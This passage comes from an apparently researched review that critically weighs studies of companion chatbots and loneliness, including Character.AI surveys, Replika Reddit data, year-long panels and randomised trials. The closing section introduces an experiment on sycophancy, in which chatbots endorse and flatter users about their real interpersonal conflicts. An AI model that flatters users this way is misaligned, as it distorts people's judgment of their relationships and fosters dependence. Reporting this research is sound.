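Zhang and colleagues also report that 92.9% of all donors had at least one companionship session, which conflicts with their figure of 47.8% for donors who didn't choose companionship. Even if every one of the 12% who chose companionship had such a session, the total would be only 54%. The paper must have described at least one of these groups wrongly.

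The team also sorted the chats by topic. The preprint gives these figures as shares of sessions:

| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Emotional and social support | 80.33% |
| Storytelling and playing characters | 77.87% |
| Romantic role play | 68.03% |
| Risky and dark role play | 30.74% |
| Debates and analysis | 24.59% |
| Philosophical and moral questions | 22.95% |

The six percentages are almost certainly shares of donors rather than sessions. Each matches a whole number of people out of 244. For example, 196 out of 244 is 80.33%, and 166 out of 244 is 68.03%. All six would be extremely unlikely to fit if the team had been counting thousands of sessions.

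The difference between counting donors and counting sessions matters because the average donor gave about 18 sessions. Someone who asked for comfort in one session and played a wizard in the other 17 would count towards the 80%. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of the sessions "revolved around" seeking support, which suggests that people use Character.AI mainly for that purpose. More likely, most donors sought support at least once, and most of the same people also made up stories.

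### Who is speaking in a role play?

Made-up stories would still be a problem even if the counting were more accurate. In one session that the team gives as a typical example of emotional support, the user asks a wise being for help with their timidity, carrying on their legacy, and their role in an ongoing conflict. The user could be describing their own life, but they sound much more like a character in a fantasy novel.

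The same doubt applies to the findings on self-disclosure. Among the conversations in which users seemed to reveal the most, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. If a user types "I can't go on without you" to a dying character in a role play, software may record a suicidal thought. Human checkers may agree with the software, but they see only the same words, so their agreement doesn't show whether the user was speaking for themselves. People also say true things through invented characters, so researchers can't simply exclude role play.

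Only the user can say whether they meant a message or wrote it in character. Researchers could show people who donated their chats a few of their own messages and ask, "Was this you or your character?" The answers could correct misreadings of the chat records.

The survey's written answers also need checking. Users were asked how chatbots had affected their lives, for better and for worse. One person wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". Another felt better at handling awkward social situations. Both were describing changes in their dealings with other people that they attributed to chatbots. But another answer to the question about benefits begins "Enhance Productivity: Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants", which describes no personal experience and reads as if a chatbot wrote it. Participants on a site that pays for surveys have some reason to use a chatbot to write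 their answers.

### Lower well-being among people who want company

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots for companionship scored lower under all three methods the team used to identify them. The table gives the preprint's figures, with and without an adjustment for how many friends and relatives each person could talk to about private matters.

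| Sign of companionship use | Difference in well-being | After adjusting for close friends and relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as main use | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| Used companionship words | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Larger share of companionship sessions in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.27 |

The first difference is as large as the one between single people and people in a relationship, with single people scoring 0.47 lower. It shrinks by half after the adjustment, although the adjusted figures also leave out how intensely people used the chatbots. Part of the difference therefore probably reflects who had few people to confide in. People with smaller social circles were somewhat more likely to choose companionship as their main use, though their donated chats contained no more companionship than other people's.

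Three of the six well-being questions are about loneliness, support and belonging. A person who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody to talk to will already score badly on those three when they install it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-time survey can't show whether the chatbot then improved or worsened users' well-being, though their title, which includes "Influence Well-Being", suggests that it can. A later survey that questioned Character.AI users a second time is better suited to that question.

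Several claims about vulnerable users go further than the results:

- Stanford HAI says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social circles. In the preprint's figures, intense users reported higher well-being than other users, and this difference was greatest among people with small circles.
- The preprint's abstract says that companionship use predicted lower well-being most strongly among people with little support from others. The test of this found no significant difference between people with small and large circles.
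- One of the preprint's headings says that the more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being. Among people who chose companionship as their main use, intensity made almost no difference. The gap widened because well-being was higher among intense users of other kinds.

The finding about disclosure is stronger. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to tell chatbots private things had clearly lower well-being. But only about 130 people chose companionship as their main use, and the result wasn't significant when the team used keywords to identify companionship. The link may also arise because people in serious trouble have more to disclose.

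I would not put much weight on the finding that more intense users reported higher well-being. On the intensity scale, people say whether they are proud to tell others that they use chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Happier people may be more likely to agree with such statements, and some people agree with most statements in any survey. Among the people who donated their chats, intensity had no significant link with well-being.

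### Replika users before and after their first post

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan and colleagues used old Reddit posts to follow Replika users for two years each. They began with 10,643 people who had posted in r/replika between January 2023 and February 2025, and picked out 3,451 who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They took each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the starting date, then collected everything the person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

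They compared these people with three other groups: posters in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; posters in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant; and posters in two general forums, one about cute animals and one about films. The last group had no natural starting date, so the team gave each person in it an artificial one.

Replika users differ from film fans in many ways, and the team used matching to make the comparison fairer. It works like this:

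1. Describe each person by their posts from the year before, including how often they posted, which words they used and how many posts showed signs of loneliness or depression.
2. Use these details to estimate how likely each person is to belong to the Replika group. This estimate is called a propensity score.
3. Sort everyone into narrow bands by their score, and drop any band with fewer than five people from either group.
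4. Compare Replika users only with people in the same band.

Matching left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. It excluded more than two-fifths of the Replika users, and these may include the most devoted ones, because people whose posts were least like anyone else's were the hardest to match.

The team then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

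effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (others after − others before)

In an invented example, 12 in every 1,000 posts by Replika users express loneliness both before and after, while the number in the comparison group falls from 12 to 6. The estimated effect is (12 − 12) − (6 − 12), or 6 extra lonely posts per 1,000. The method removes constant differences between the groups and changes that affect both equally. But it assumes that without Replika, its users would have changed as much as the others did.

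### Twice as lonely, or six posts in a thousand

Yuan and colleagues used software to search the posts for signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The table gives their results in relative and absolute terms. The researchers don't state the units of the absolute figures, which appear to be percentage points and are converted here to posts per 1,000.

| Replika users compared with | Loneliness, relative | Loneliness, posts per 1,000 | Suicidal thoughts, relative | Suicidal thoughts, posts per 1,000 |
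|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posters in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums | +91% | +5.8 | +52% | +13.9 |
| Posters in voice assistant forums | +106% | +5.8 | +28% | +9.5 |
| Other Reddit users | +63% | +4.4 | +38% | +6.1 |

The 106% increase in posts expressing loneliness amounts to about six more posts in every thousand, because few posts expressed loneliness to begin with. It does not mean that Replika made people twice as lonely. Six more posts can still matter, especially if one person wrote all of them. The figures for suicidal thoughts are larger in absolute terms and more worrying.

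The word "increase" is also misleading for loneliness, because the main change was a drop in the comparison groups. The share of lonely posts fell by 43%, 47% and 30% in those three groups, while among Replika users it rose by only about 3% of its earlier level. For suicidal thoughts, the share rose by about 12% among Replika users and fell by between 10% and 19% in the comparison groups.

Regression to the mean could produce some of this. To match a lonely Replika user, the team needed an equally lonely-sounding film fan, who was probably having an unusually bad year, while the Replika user may have been having an ordinary one. The film fan would then be likely to improve more, making Replika seem harmful even if it had no effect. A whole year of posts is a steadier measure than one questionnaire, which should reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

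### A first post is not a first conversation

The starting date is also a weak point. People may use Replika for months before they post about it, in which case the "before" year includes some of the time they were using it. One example post in the paper thanks a chatbot for its company "over the past year". Another is from someone who hasn't started using Replika yet. This person is losing friends, has little money, and asks whether Replika would help and is worth the price.

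That second post also shows how the forum can affect the results. The team defined the starting date so that nobody in the Replika group had posted in a Replika forum before it. Everything they wrote there therefore falls in the "after" year, and people in those forums talk about loneliness. The ChatGPT users had joined forums where many people talk about software. The paper's description of its method does not mention removing posts made in the Replika forums.

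The software learned to recognise loneliness from the words and short phrases used in r/lonely. It would probably flag "I was so lonely before I met my Replika", even though the writer is crediting Replika with relieving their loneliness. Another of the paper's findings has the same problem. Yuan and colleagues report that Replika users' language became more focused on other people, which they treat as a benefit. But anyone who starts writing about "my Replika" and what "she" said will use more of the words that such a measure counts.

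Luka removed erotic role play from Replika in early 2023, soon after the start of the period from which the team drew its users. Some people probably wrote their first post because of the removal, so their "after" year starts with the loss of something they valued. Sad posts from that spring are evidence about Luka's decision more than about talking to a chatbot. The sadness is still an effect of having had a Replika, but it might not have occurred if Luka had changed nothing.

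The team could test all of these explanations with data it already has. It could repeat the analysis without posts from the Replika forums, and then separately for people who first posted in 2024. It could also add a comparison group of people who had just joined another forum about relationships. If the difference remained after these checks, I would take it much more seriously.

The best argument for the finding as it stands is that loneliness and suicidal thoughts changed in the same direction compared with all three groups, which makes a fluke unlikely. Other results depend heavily on the choice of group. Replika users' posting frequency rose compared with voice assistant users but fell compared with the other two groups. The consistent result doesn't rule out an effect of the forum, though, because none of the three groups had just joined a place where people discuss their loneliness.

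### Comfort in the interviews

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, chosen from 573 people who responded to notices on Reddit and Facebook. On average, these 18 felt isolated or left out a little more often than "some of the time". Many described comfort and confidence. A widowed man who kept running out of things to say to a friend rehearsed with the fictional character most like that friend. He said it helped him get his thoughts in order. Another participant, whose girlfriend had died, talked to a celebrity character who was positive in the way she had been.

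Some accounts were much less happy. A woman in her late teens or early twenties credited Replika with teaching her to stop rushing into decisions, but also said she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." When she tried to put people first, it never worked, and she ended up alone in bed, chatting. Another participant said his chatbot advised him to look for more people to talk to, "but then there was no one with me".

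The study can't establish the team's conclusion, drawn from the interviews and Reddit posts together, that users feel comforted while their posts reveal that they are getting lonelier. The interviewees were different people from the Reddit users, so the team did not compare anyone's account with that person's own posts. Seven of the 18 interviewees also did not list Replika among the apps they used.

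The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because a person can feel brief relief and still be lonely over the long term. The young woman who gave up on friends described her own withdrawal clearly when someone asked. Her posts might have shown less of it, since a person who is content with Replika has little reason to write anything sad on Reddit.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, is more cautious than Aalto University's headline, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Aledavood calls the effects "highly context dependent" and says that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

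### Two per cent of ChatGPT messages

Surveys and records seem to differ most sharply on ChatGPT. In the industry report that Dai and colleagues cite in their study of r/ChatGPT, about 2% of ChatGPT messages were classed as social or emotional. In Pew's survey, one adult in ten reported using a chatbot for emotional support or advice, or about one in five of those who used chatbots at all. Both people who worry about AI companionship and people who think the worries are overblown can therefore cite a figure in their favor.

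Both can be right, because one counts messages and the other counts people. In every row of this table, 100 hypothetical users each send 50 messages a week, and 100 of the 5,000 total messages (2%) are personal.

| Users who send personal messages | Personal messages each per week | Their other messages each per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 49 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |

The second row fits Pew's figure. The third describes two people who use ChatGPT only for company and whose friendships are most at risk. Readers can't distinguish these situations from a share of messages.

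The time span also affects the comparison. Someone who confided in ChatGPT during one bad week in March could truthfully tell a pollster in May that they had used it for support, but those messages would be a small share of six months of chats mostly about recipes and spreadsheets.

The results also depend on how messages are classified. Suppose the man in the invented example asks ChatGPT to help him word a reply to a party invitation. Software could reasonably classify this as writing, though it may do more for his friendships than an hour of sympathy. It is even harder to tell from chat records how users would describe their relationship with ChatGPT. A woman who jokes with it while it fixes her code may tell a pollster that it is a bit like a friend, even if none of her messages are emotional.

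Two per cent of messages is still 20 million out of every billion. To find out how many people send them, a company would have to count users and report how many sent at least one personal message in six months and how many sent little else. It has the records to do this, and could publish the totals without exposing anyone's conversations.

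## Surveys that follow the same users for a year

Two teams have followed the same chatbot users for about a year. Surveying people along the way means they don't have to remember in December how lonely they were in January. Both teams found that social use of chatbots went with slightly worse outcomes later, but this link could have other causes.

### Which comes first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four and 466 answered three. The remaining 704 answered only one or two, and responses from people who answered only once can't be used to measure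 change.

In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people. Social purposes included companionship, regular conversation and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to take a job could count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use, depending on the survey.

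With surveys four months apart, researchers can use the same answers to ask two questions. In simplified form, with months as examples:

isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January

The coefficients a and c measure how much people's isolation and chatbot use persist from January to May. If b is above zero, then among people who were equally isolated in January, those who used chatbots more were more isolated by May. If d is above zero, then among people who used chatbots equally in January, the more isolated ones used them more by May. A one-time survey can't separate b from d, so the Elon poll could not show whether AI friends replace human ones or people with few friends turn to AI.

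Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk calls the effect of chatbot use on later isolation "small" and the reverse effect "similarly sized".

### Isolation changed, but social connection did not

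Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. They also used a broader measure of social connection, which tends to change less over time. People who felt less connected increased their chatbot use over the next four months, but increased use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she would not expect chatbots to "reshape our whole self-image" and that their effect shows up more in feelings of isolation.

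That may be right, but the result could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and researchers who test several links will sometimes find a significant one by luck. A small effect on a measure that hardly changes is also difficult to detect, so they haven't shown that chatbots have no effect on social connection. People can also feel isolated without seeing others less often.

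*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, found a more mixed pattern. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But students who felt supported also tended to become more anxious about dealing with people, and anxious students tended to become lonelier.

Lasting differences between people can distort all such results. For example, two people might both rate their isolation as 4 out of 7 in January. One uses a chatbot and usually scores 5 but is having a good month, while the other doesn't use one and usually scores 3 but is having a bad month. By May both will probably have moved back towards their usual scores, and the chatbot will seem to have made its user lonelier.

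A stricter analysis compares each person with their own average to test whether people feel more isolated than usual after using chatbots more than usual. This requires at least three surveys. Folk describes the result as an effect of "changes in chatbot use", which suggests an analysis of this kind. The researchers who surveyed the students also tried one, but their model failed to reach a stable solution.

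Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as a breakup, a move or a new baby. People who went through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. This seems to count against the idea that breakups lead people to start using chatbots, but the analysis could easily miss someone who started within a week of the breakup. That person would report both the breakup and the chatbot use in the same survey, while the researchers looked for a change by the next one. If the person had stopped by then, their chatbot use might even seem to have fallen after the breakup.

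### Why two small effects don't make a spiral

Folk called the result "suggestive of a negative feedback loop", in which lonely people turn to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier. But he warned 404 Media against the word "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

Even if chatbot use and isolation each increase the other, small effects don't produce much of a spiral. As an illustration, each effect could be 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), with 60% of any change in isolation or chatbot use carrying over to the next survey. These numbers are invented, but 0.05 is a reasonable reading of "small". If someone's chatbot use then jumps once by a full standard deviation, their isolation rises by 0.05 after four months, peaks at 0.06 after eight and then fades. Less than 1% of the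 rise over the first 16 months comes from feedback, in which added isolation increases chatbot use, which then increases isolation further.

On the same assumptions, someone who kept their use at the higher level would fare worse, with their isolation gradually rising by about 0.125 standard deviations and then leveling off.

### Character.AI users a year later

The other follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is by several of the researchers who had collected Character.AI users' chats. It surveyed 1,182 American users between September 2024 and September 2025, then 439 of them again about a year after their first answers. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, so the study includes some of the people whom surveys of current users miss.

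Of the 331 people still using the chatbots after a year, 173 had described their relationship with them in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so at the end. Some of this increase may come from fuller answers, since more people mentioned several kinds of use the second time. The share who described a supportive companion rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%, and the share who described a romantic or intimate partner rose from 3.3% to 3.6%, or by about one person. If the 108 who quit are included, about half of the 439 were using chatbots for companionship at the end.

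People who mainly wanted companionship at the start were as likely to quit as others. A better predictor was intensity, a scale based on how much time people say they spend with the chatbots and how attached they say they are to them. People who scored one standard deviation above average had almost twice the odds of still using the chatbots a year later.

Intense users were also more likely to use the chatbots for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for companionship use at the start. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that companionship can grow out of repeated use, as many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe. But the intensity scale includes questions about how many chatbots a person can talk to about private matters and whether they would be sorry to lose them, so someone who scores high on those questions already treats chatbots somewhat like companions.

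### Very small links with well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with the same six statements at the start and the end. They found no significant direct link between chatbot use at the start and well-being a year later, once they had allowed for earlier well-being and later use. They did find indirect links through continued use. For intensity, the calculation has two steps:

1. People who used the chatbots more intensely at the start tended to do so a year later, with a coefficient of 0.42.
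2. People who used them more intensely at the end had slightly lower well-being than their starting scores would predict, with a coefficient of −0.08.

Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.03. The table shows the results for all four measures of use, in standard deviations of well-being.

| Chatbot use at the start | Direct link with later well-being | Indirect link through continued use |
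|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to share private things | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from users' stated purposes | −0.03 | −0.01 |

None of the direct links is statistically significant, nor is the last indirect one. According to the paper's subtitle, sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being". This holds when a language model identifies companionship from users' descriptions, but not when users state their own purposes.

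The indirect link of −0.03 is tiny in practice. Judging by the published scores for each statement, a standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, so −0.03 is about 0.04 points. Answering one of the six statements one point lower reduces a person's average by 0.17 points. The indirect link is therefore equivalent to only one in four intense users lowering one answer by one point.

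A tiny average change can still hide serious harm to a few people. If two in every 100 intense users fell by two points and nobody else changed, the average would also fall by 0.04 points. The user in the earlier survey who wrote that they no longer talked to their husband could be one of those two, and this analysis would not identify them.

The order of events is also not entirely clear, even over a year, because the second step of the calculation uses reports of chatbot use and well-being that people gave in the same sitting. Someone whose father died that spring may be unhappier and also talking to a chatbot more, and the calculation would treat the chatbot use as the cause of the unhappiness.

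Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating people's use in the middle of the year as a blend of their first and last answers. The link with well-being stayed negative, but it shrank as they gave more weight to the first answers. It would shrink this way if recent use matters most, but also if unhappy people turn to chatbots. The blend adds no information about the months in between, so it can't show which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people with low well-being at the start used chatbots more later, although Folk and Dunn ran a similar test for isolation.

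### Time with other people

Zhang and colleagues asked only in the second survey how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week, from under ten minutes to more than three hours. People who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others (a coefficient of −0.17), as did those who used them more for companionship (−0.14) or were more willing to tell them private things (−0.15). People who spent more time with others had higher well-being. The team multiplied these two associations and got an indirect link to well-being of about −0.02 for each kind of use, which they regard as support for social displacement.

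A coefficient of −0.17 means that the intensity of chatbot use accounts for only about 3% of the differences in time spent with people. Being male was more strongly associated with spending less time with others (−0.22).

The figures don't support the abstract's claim that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and lower well-being. For intensity, about −0.02 of the link runs through time with people and −0.06 does not, so time with people accounts for less than a third of the link. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but among the 331 people who had kept using the chatbots, the corresponding figure was −0.11 and was significant.

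The larger problem is that nobody asked users at the start how much time they spent with people. Someone who spent 20 minutes a day with others at the end of the year may have spent 20 minutes at the beginning too, in which case the chatbot didn't reduce that time. An illness that keeps someone at home could lead them both to see fewer people and to use the chatbot more. The question also left out phone calls, so if the man in the invented example talked to a chatbot instead of calling his sister, his answer would not change.

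Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asked users directly about displacement. The survey covered 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the past three months. They rated how far they agreed with statements about displacement, such as that chatting with AI now takes up time they once gave to friends or family. People who agreed more were lonelier (a correlation of 0.36) and used the apps more (0.44). But some of the second correlation comes from the wording, because one statement begins "Because I often chat with AI", and only people who chat often can easily agree with it.

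The same people also reported how often they saw friends or family in person each week, and this had a correlation of only −0.19 with the displacement they described. The two answers needn't match closely, because a student who has gone from seeing friends six evenings a week to four has lost more company than someone who always saw them once a week, but still sees them more often. Still, such a weak correlation is a reason not to treat users' impressions of displacement as a measure of actual displacement, and Xiao warns against doing so.

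Experiments provide stronger evidence that AI use can reduce time with people. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), adults assigned to daily personal conversations with AI ate dinner alone more often. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people in person.

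### Who came back

Of the 1,182 people in the first Character.AI survey, 63% did not take part in the second. This dropout is less damaging than it sounds because about 704 of them had left Prolific, the site through which Zhang and colleagues recruited, and the team could not contact them. Of the about 478 people still on Prolific, 92% answered again, so few can have refused because they were tired of talking about chatbots.

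Those who returned still differed from those who did not. People one standard deviation above average in well-being had about 27% lower odds of returning, and people one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use had about 37% lower odds. Happy users and heavy users are therefore underrepresented in the follow-up. The team adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, based largely on their answers to the first survey. They acknowledge that the adjustment can't remove bias caused by reasons for dropping out that they did not record, such as a new job that left someone no time for surveys.

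The dropouts also make it misleading to compare the two surveys' average scores. Character.AI users' average well-being across the six statements was 4.8 in the first survey and 4.4 a year later. But the first average covers all 1,182 people, and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who had lower well-being to begin with. If those 439 had averaged 4.4 at the start and the other 743 had averaged 5.0, the two surveys would have produced these same averages even if nobody's well-being had changed. A fair comparison would use both scores from the same 439 people.

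The share of people who use chatbots for companionship is also hard to compare between the two surveys, because people picked one main purpose from a list in the first and rated each purpose separately in the second.

### What an earlier answer adds

Follow-up surveys avoid the mistake that Conway and Ross's students made when recalling their earlier study skills, because memory can't alter a loneliness score recorded in January. Researchers could also ask the same people in December how lonely they had been in January, then compare their answers with the recorded scores. This would take little extra work and would show how far to trust chatbot users who say they have changed.

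Both studies still rely on self-reports. Participants estimated how much they had used chatbots, over a week in one study and four months in the other, and a person in a gloomy mood may overestimate both their isolation and the time they spend online. Records from the apps would correct the estimates of time but not those of isolation.

These designs also cannot rule out other causes that change during the year. Comparing people with their own average removes the influence of stable traits such as shyness. Asking about life events helps account for changes that have a date, but not for gradual ones, such as a marriage that slowly becomes less close or a depression that worsens. If a woman's closest friend drifts away over the spring, she may talk to a chatbot more by summer and be lonelier by autumn. Her survey answers would look like evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, even if she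 would have been lonelier still without one.

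## Randomised trials of chatbot companionship

Random assignment accounts for gradual changes, such as a close friend drifting away, that year-long surveys can't rule out as explanations. The drawback is that most people in a trial use the chatbot because a researcher asked them to.

### Replika or Wordle

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They checked compliance using time-stamped screenshots. A total of 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

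Guingrich and Graziano measured effects on relationships in two ways. They asked participants how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, so participants had to judge the task's effect themselves. They also used an 18-item social health scale, with items on whether people are happy with their friendships, for instance, or would have support in a crisis. The scale is also self-reported, but participants can answer it without judging what caused their situation.

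After three weeks, neither measure differed significantly between the groups, nor did loneliness. People gave Replika about as much credit for their relationships as others gave word games. With fewer than 80 people per group, the trial would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

Participants in the Replika group who anthropomorphised the chatbot more, for example by agreeing that it could feel love or was conscious of itself, were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (the correlation was 0.71 on the last day). But their social health scores did not differ significantly from those of participants who anthropomorphised it less.

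Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that people who anthropomorphised Replika more would show greater *changes* in social health, but their test compared anthropomorphism with each person's average score. Someone who rose steadily from 3 to 5 would have about the same average as someone who stayed at 4 throughout. It is therefore still unclear whether the people who credited Replika improved more than the rest. The data are public, and this would be easy to check.

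Guingrich and Graziano also conclude that chatbots influence human relationships through anthropomorphism. People who wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a bigger social impact, whether good or bad. However, the trial randomised only who got Replika, not how humanlike they found it. The same pattern would appear if some people tended to give high ratings to everything.

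Some players attributed a mind to the word games, perhaps as a sort of opponent, and those players also reported a bigger impact on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33, against 0.52 for Replika). It seems unlikely that seeing a mind in a word game changed anyone's relationships, so some of the correlation in the Replika group probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires.

The groups differed on one measure, the wish for company, support or someone to talk to. This wish was stronger among the Replika users after one week and after two, averaging 1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale at the end of the first week, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe it as a rise caused by the chatbot, which may be right, but the word games could also have distracted the people who played them from wanting company.

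### Relief that starts again each day

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found a much more favourable result when they measured loneliness immediately before and after a conversation. In a single 15-minute session, a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Being asked about loneliness twice might prompt people to report an improvement, so the team ran another experiment in which they asked only afterwards, and again found a benefit.

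They also asked people to predict how a chatbot would affect their loneliness, and people underestimated the relief it gave. Someone who says "a chatbot would never have helped me" is making a similar guess, though about the past rather than the future. Users may therefore credit a chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway, or dismiss a chatbot that would have helped them.

In a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the chatbot relieved loneliness each day. In a later review, De Freitas explains that the benefits persisted but did not accumulate from one session to the next, so the summary that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" does not mean that loneliness fell further each day. In an invented example, a woman's loneliness might fall from 40 to 33 during each evening's chat and return to 40 by the following evening. She could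 truthfully say that the chatbot helped her every night, even though she was as lonely at the end of the week as at the start.

The team compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simple chatbot that could do only basic tasks. They attributed the reduction in loneliness mainly to users feeling heard, which explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competently the chatbot conversed.

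According to *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier just after discussing a topic with a chatbot than after writing a journal entry about the same topic.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, compared chatbots and journals over a longer period and added a human alternative. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen first-year student, chatted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Li designed Sam to be consistently supportive, using principles from research on relationships.

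UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot, Sam, did no better than journaling. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat, which is consistent with the short experiments.

De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, a version with memory might have done better as a substitute for a friend. Students who have met may also run into each other on campus or be introduced to each other's friends. This is part of what people can offer and chatbots can't, but it means that the trial compared texting a chatbot with both meeting and texting a person.

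Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who thinks a conversation with a chatbot lacks the sense of being known by another person. His view may still be consistent with the finding about feeling heard, because 15 minutes may be enough for people to feel heard by a program but not to feel known by anyone.

Most lonely people don't have a researcher to assign them a partner. For a student who would otherwise text nobody, the comparison between Sam and the journal is more relevant, and it showed no detectable effect of Sam.

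*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports better results for Flourish, an AI app built to improve well-being. Students given the app became less lonely and felt they belonged more than students who did not get it. Flourish may suit students better than Sam did. But its users knew they had been given something that was supposed to help, while the comparison group had no app, so expectations could also explain the difference. Conway and Ross's students also believed that their study-skills course had worked. Li's journal writers at least had a daily task, although they may not have expected much from writing one sentence.

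### A month with ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the trial and a second study.

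Guingrich and Graziano summarise the best-known results, none of which come from the random assignment. Across all the groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, both changes could be due to the time of year or to people settling back towards their usual state. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But time spent was not randomly assigned, and lonely people may have talked for longer, so this correlation is no better evidence of cause than the same correlation in a survey.

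The comparison between topics is stronger. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report whether participants said they would choose AI, a human, both or neither for talking about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
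| Anything | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

People's preferences about confiding in AI or a human hardly changed after a month of impersonal chat. In the personal group, more people were willing to confide in AI and fewer were willing to confide in a human, and both changes differed significantly from those in the impersonal group. Among people who could discuss anything, only the shift towards AI was clearly larger than in the impersonal group.

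However, the personal group was already keener on AI than the impersonal group before the month began, at 31.6% against 20.2%. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 100 trials. Dropout may explain the gap. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey and only 981 entered the analysis, because the team excluded those who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. People who dislike telling a machine about their lives may have been more likely to quit when that was their task. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but those who stayed could still have been more likely than others to warm to AI.

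The answers are also about what participants would do, and nobody recorded whether they actually took fewer problems to their friends during the month. Even in the personal group, 72.3% said they would still choose a human.

### Flattery and quarrels

Some users ask a chatbot about a friend or partner and then act on the answer, so experiments on advice are more relevant to claims such as "it made me leave him". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sycophancy, AI's tendency to agree with and flatter users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as readily as commercial models do or to one that did not flatter them.

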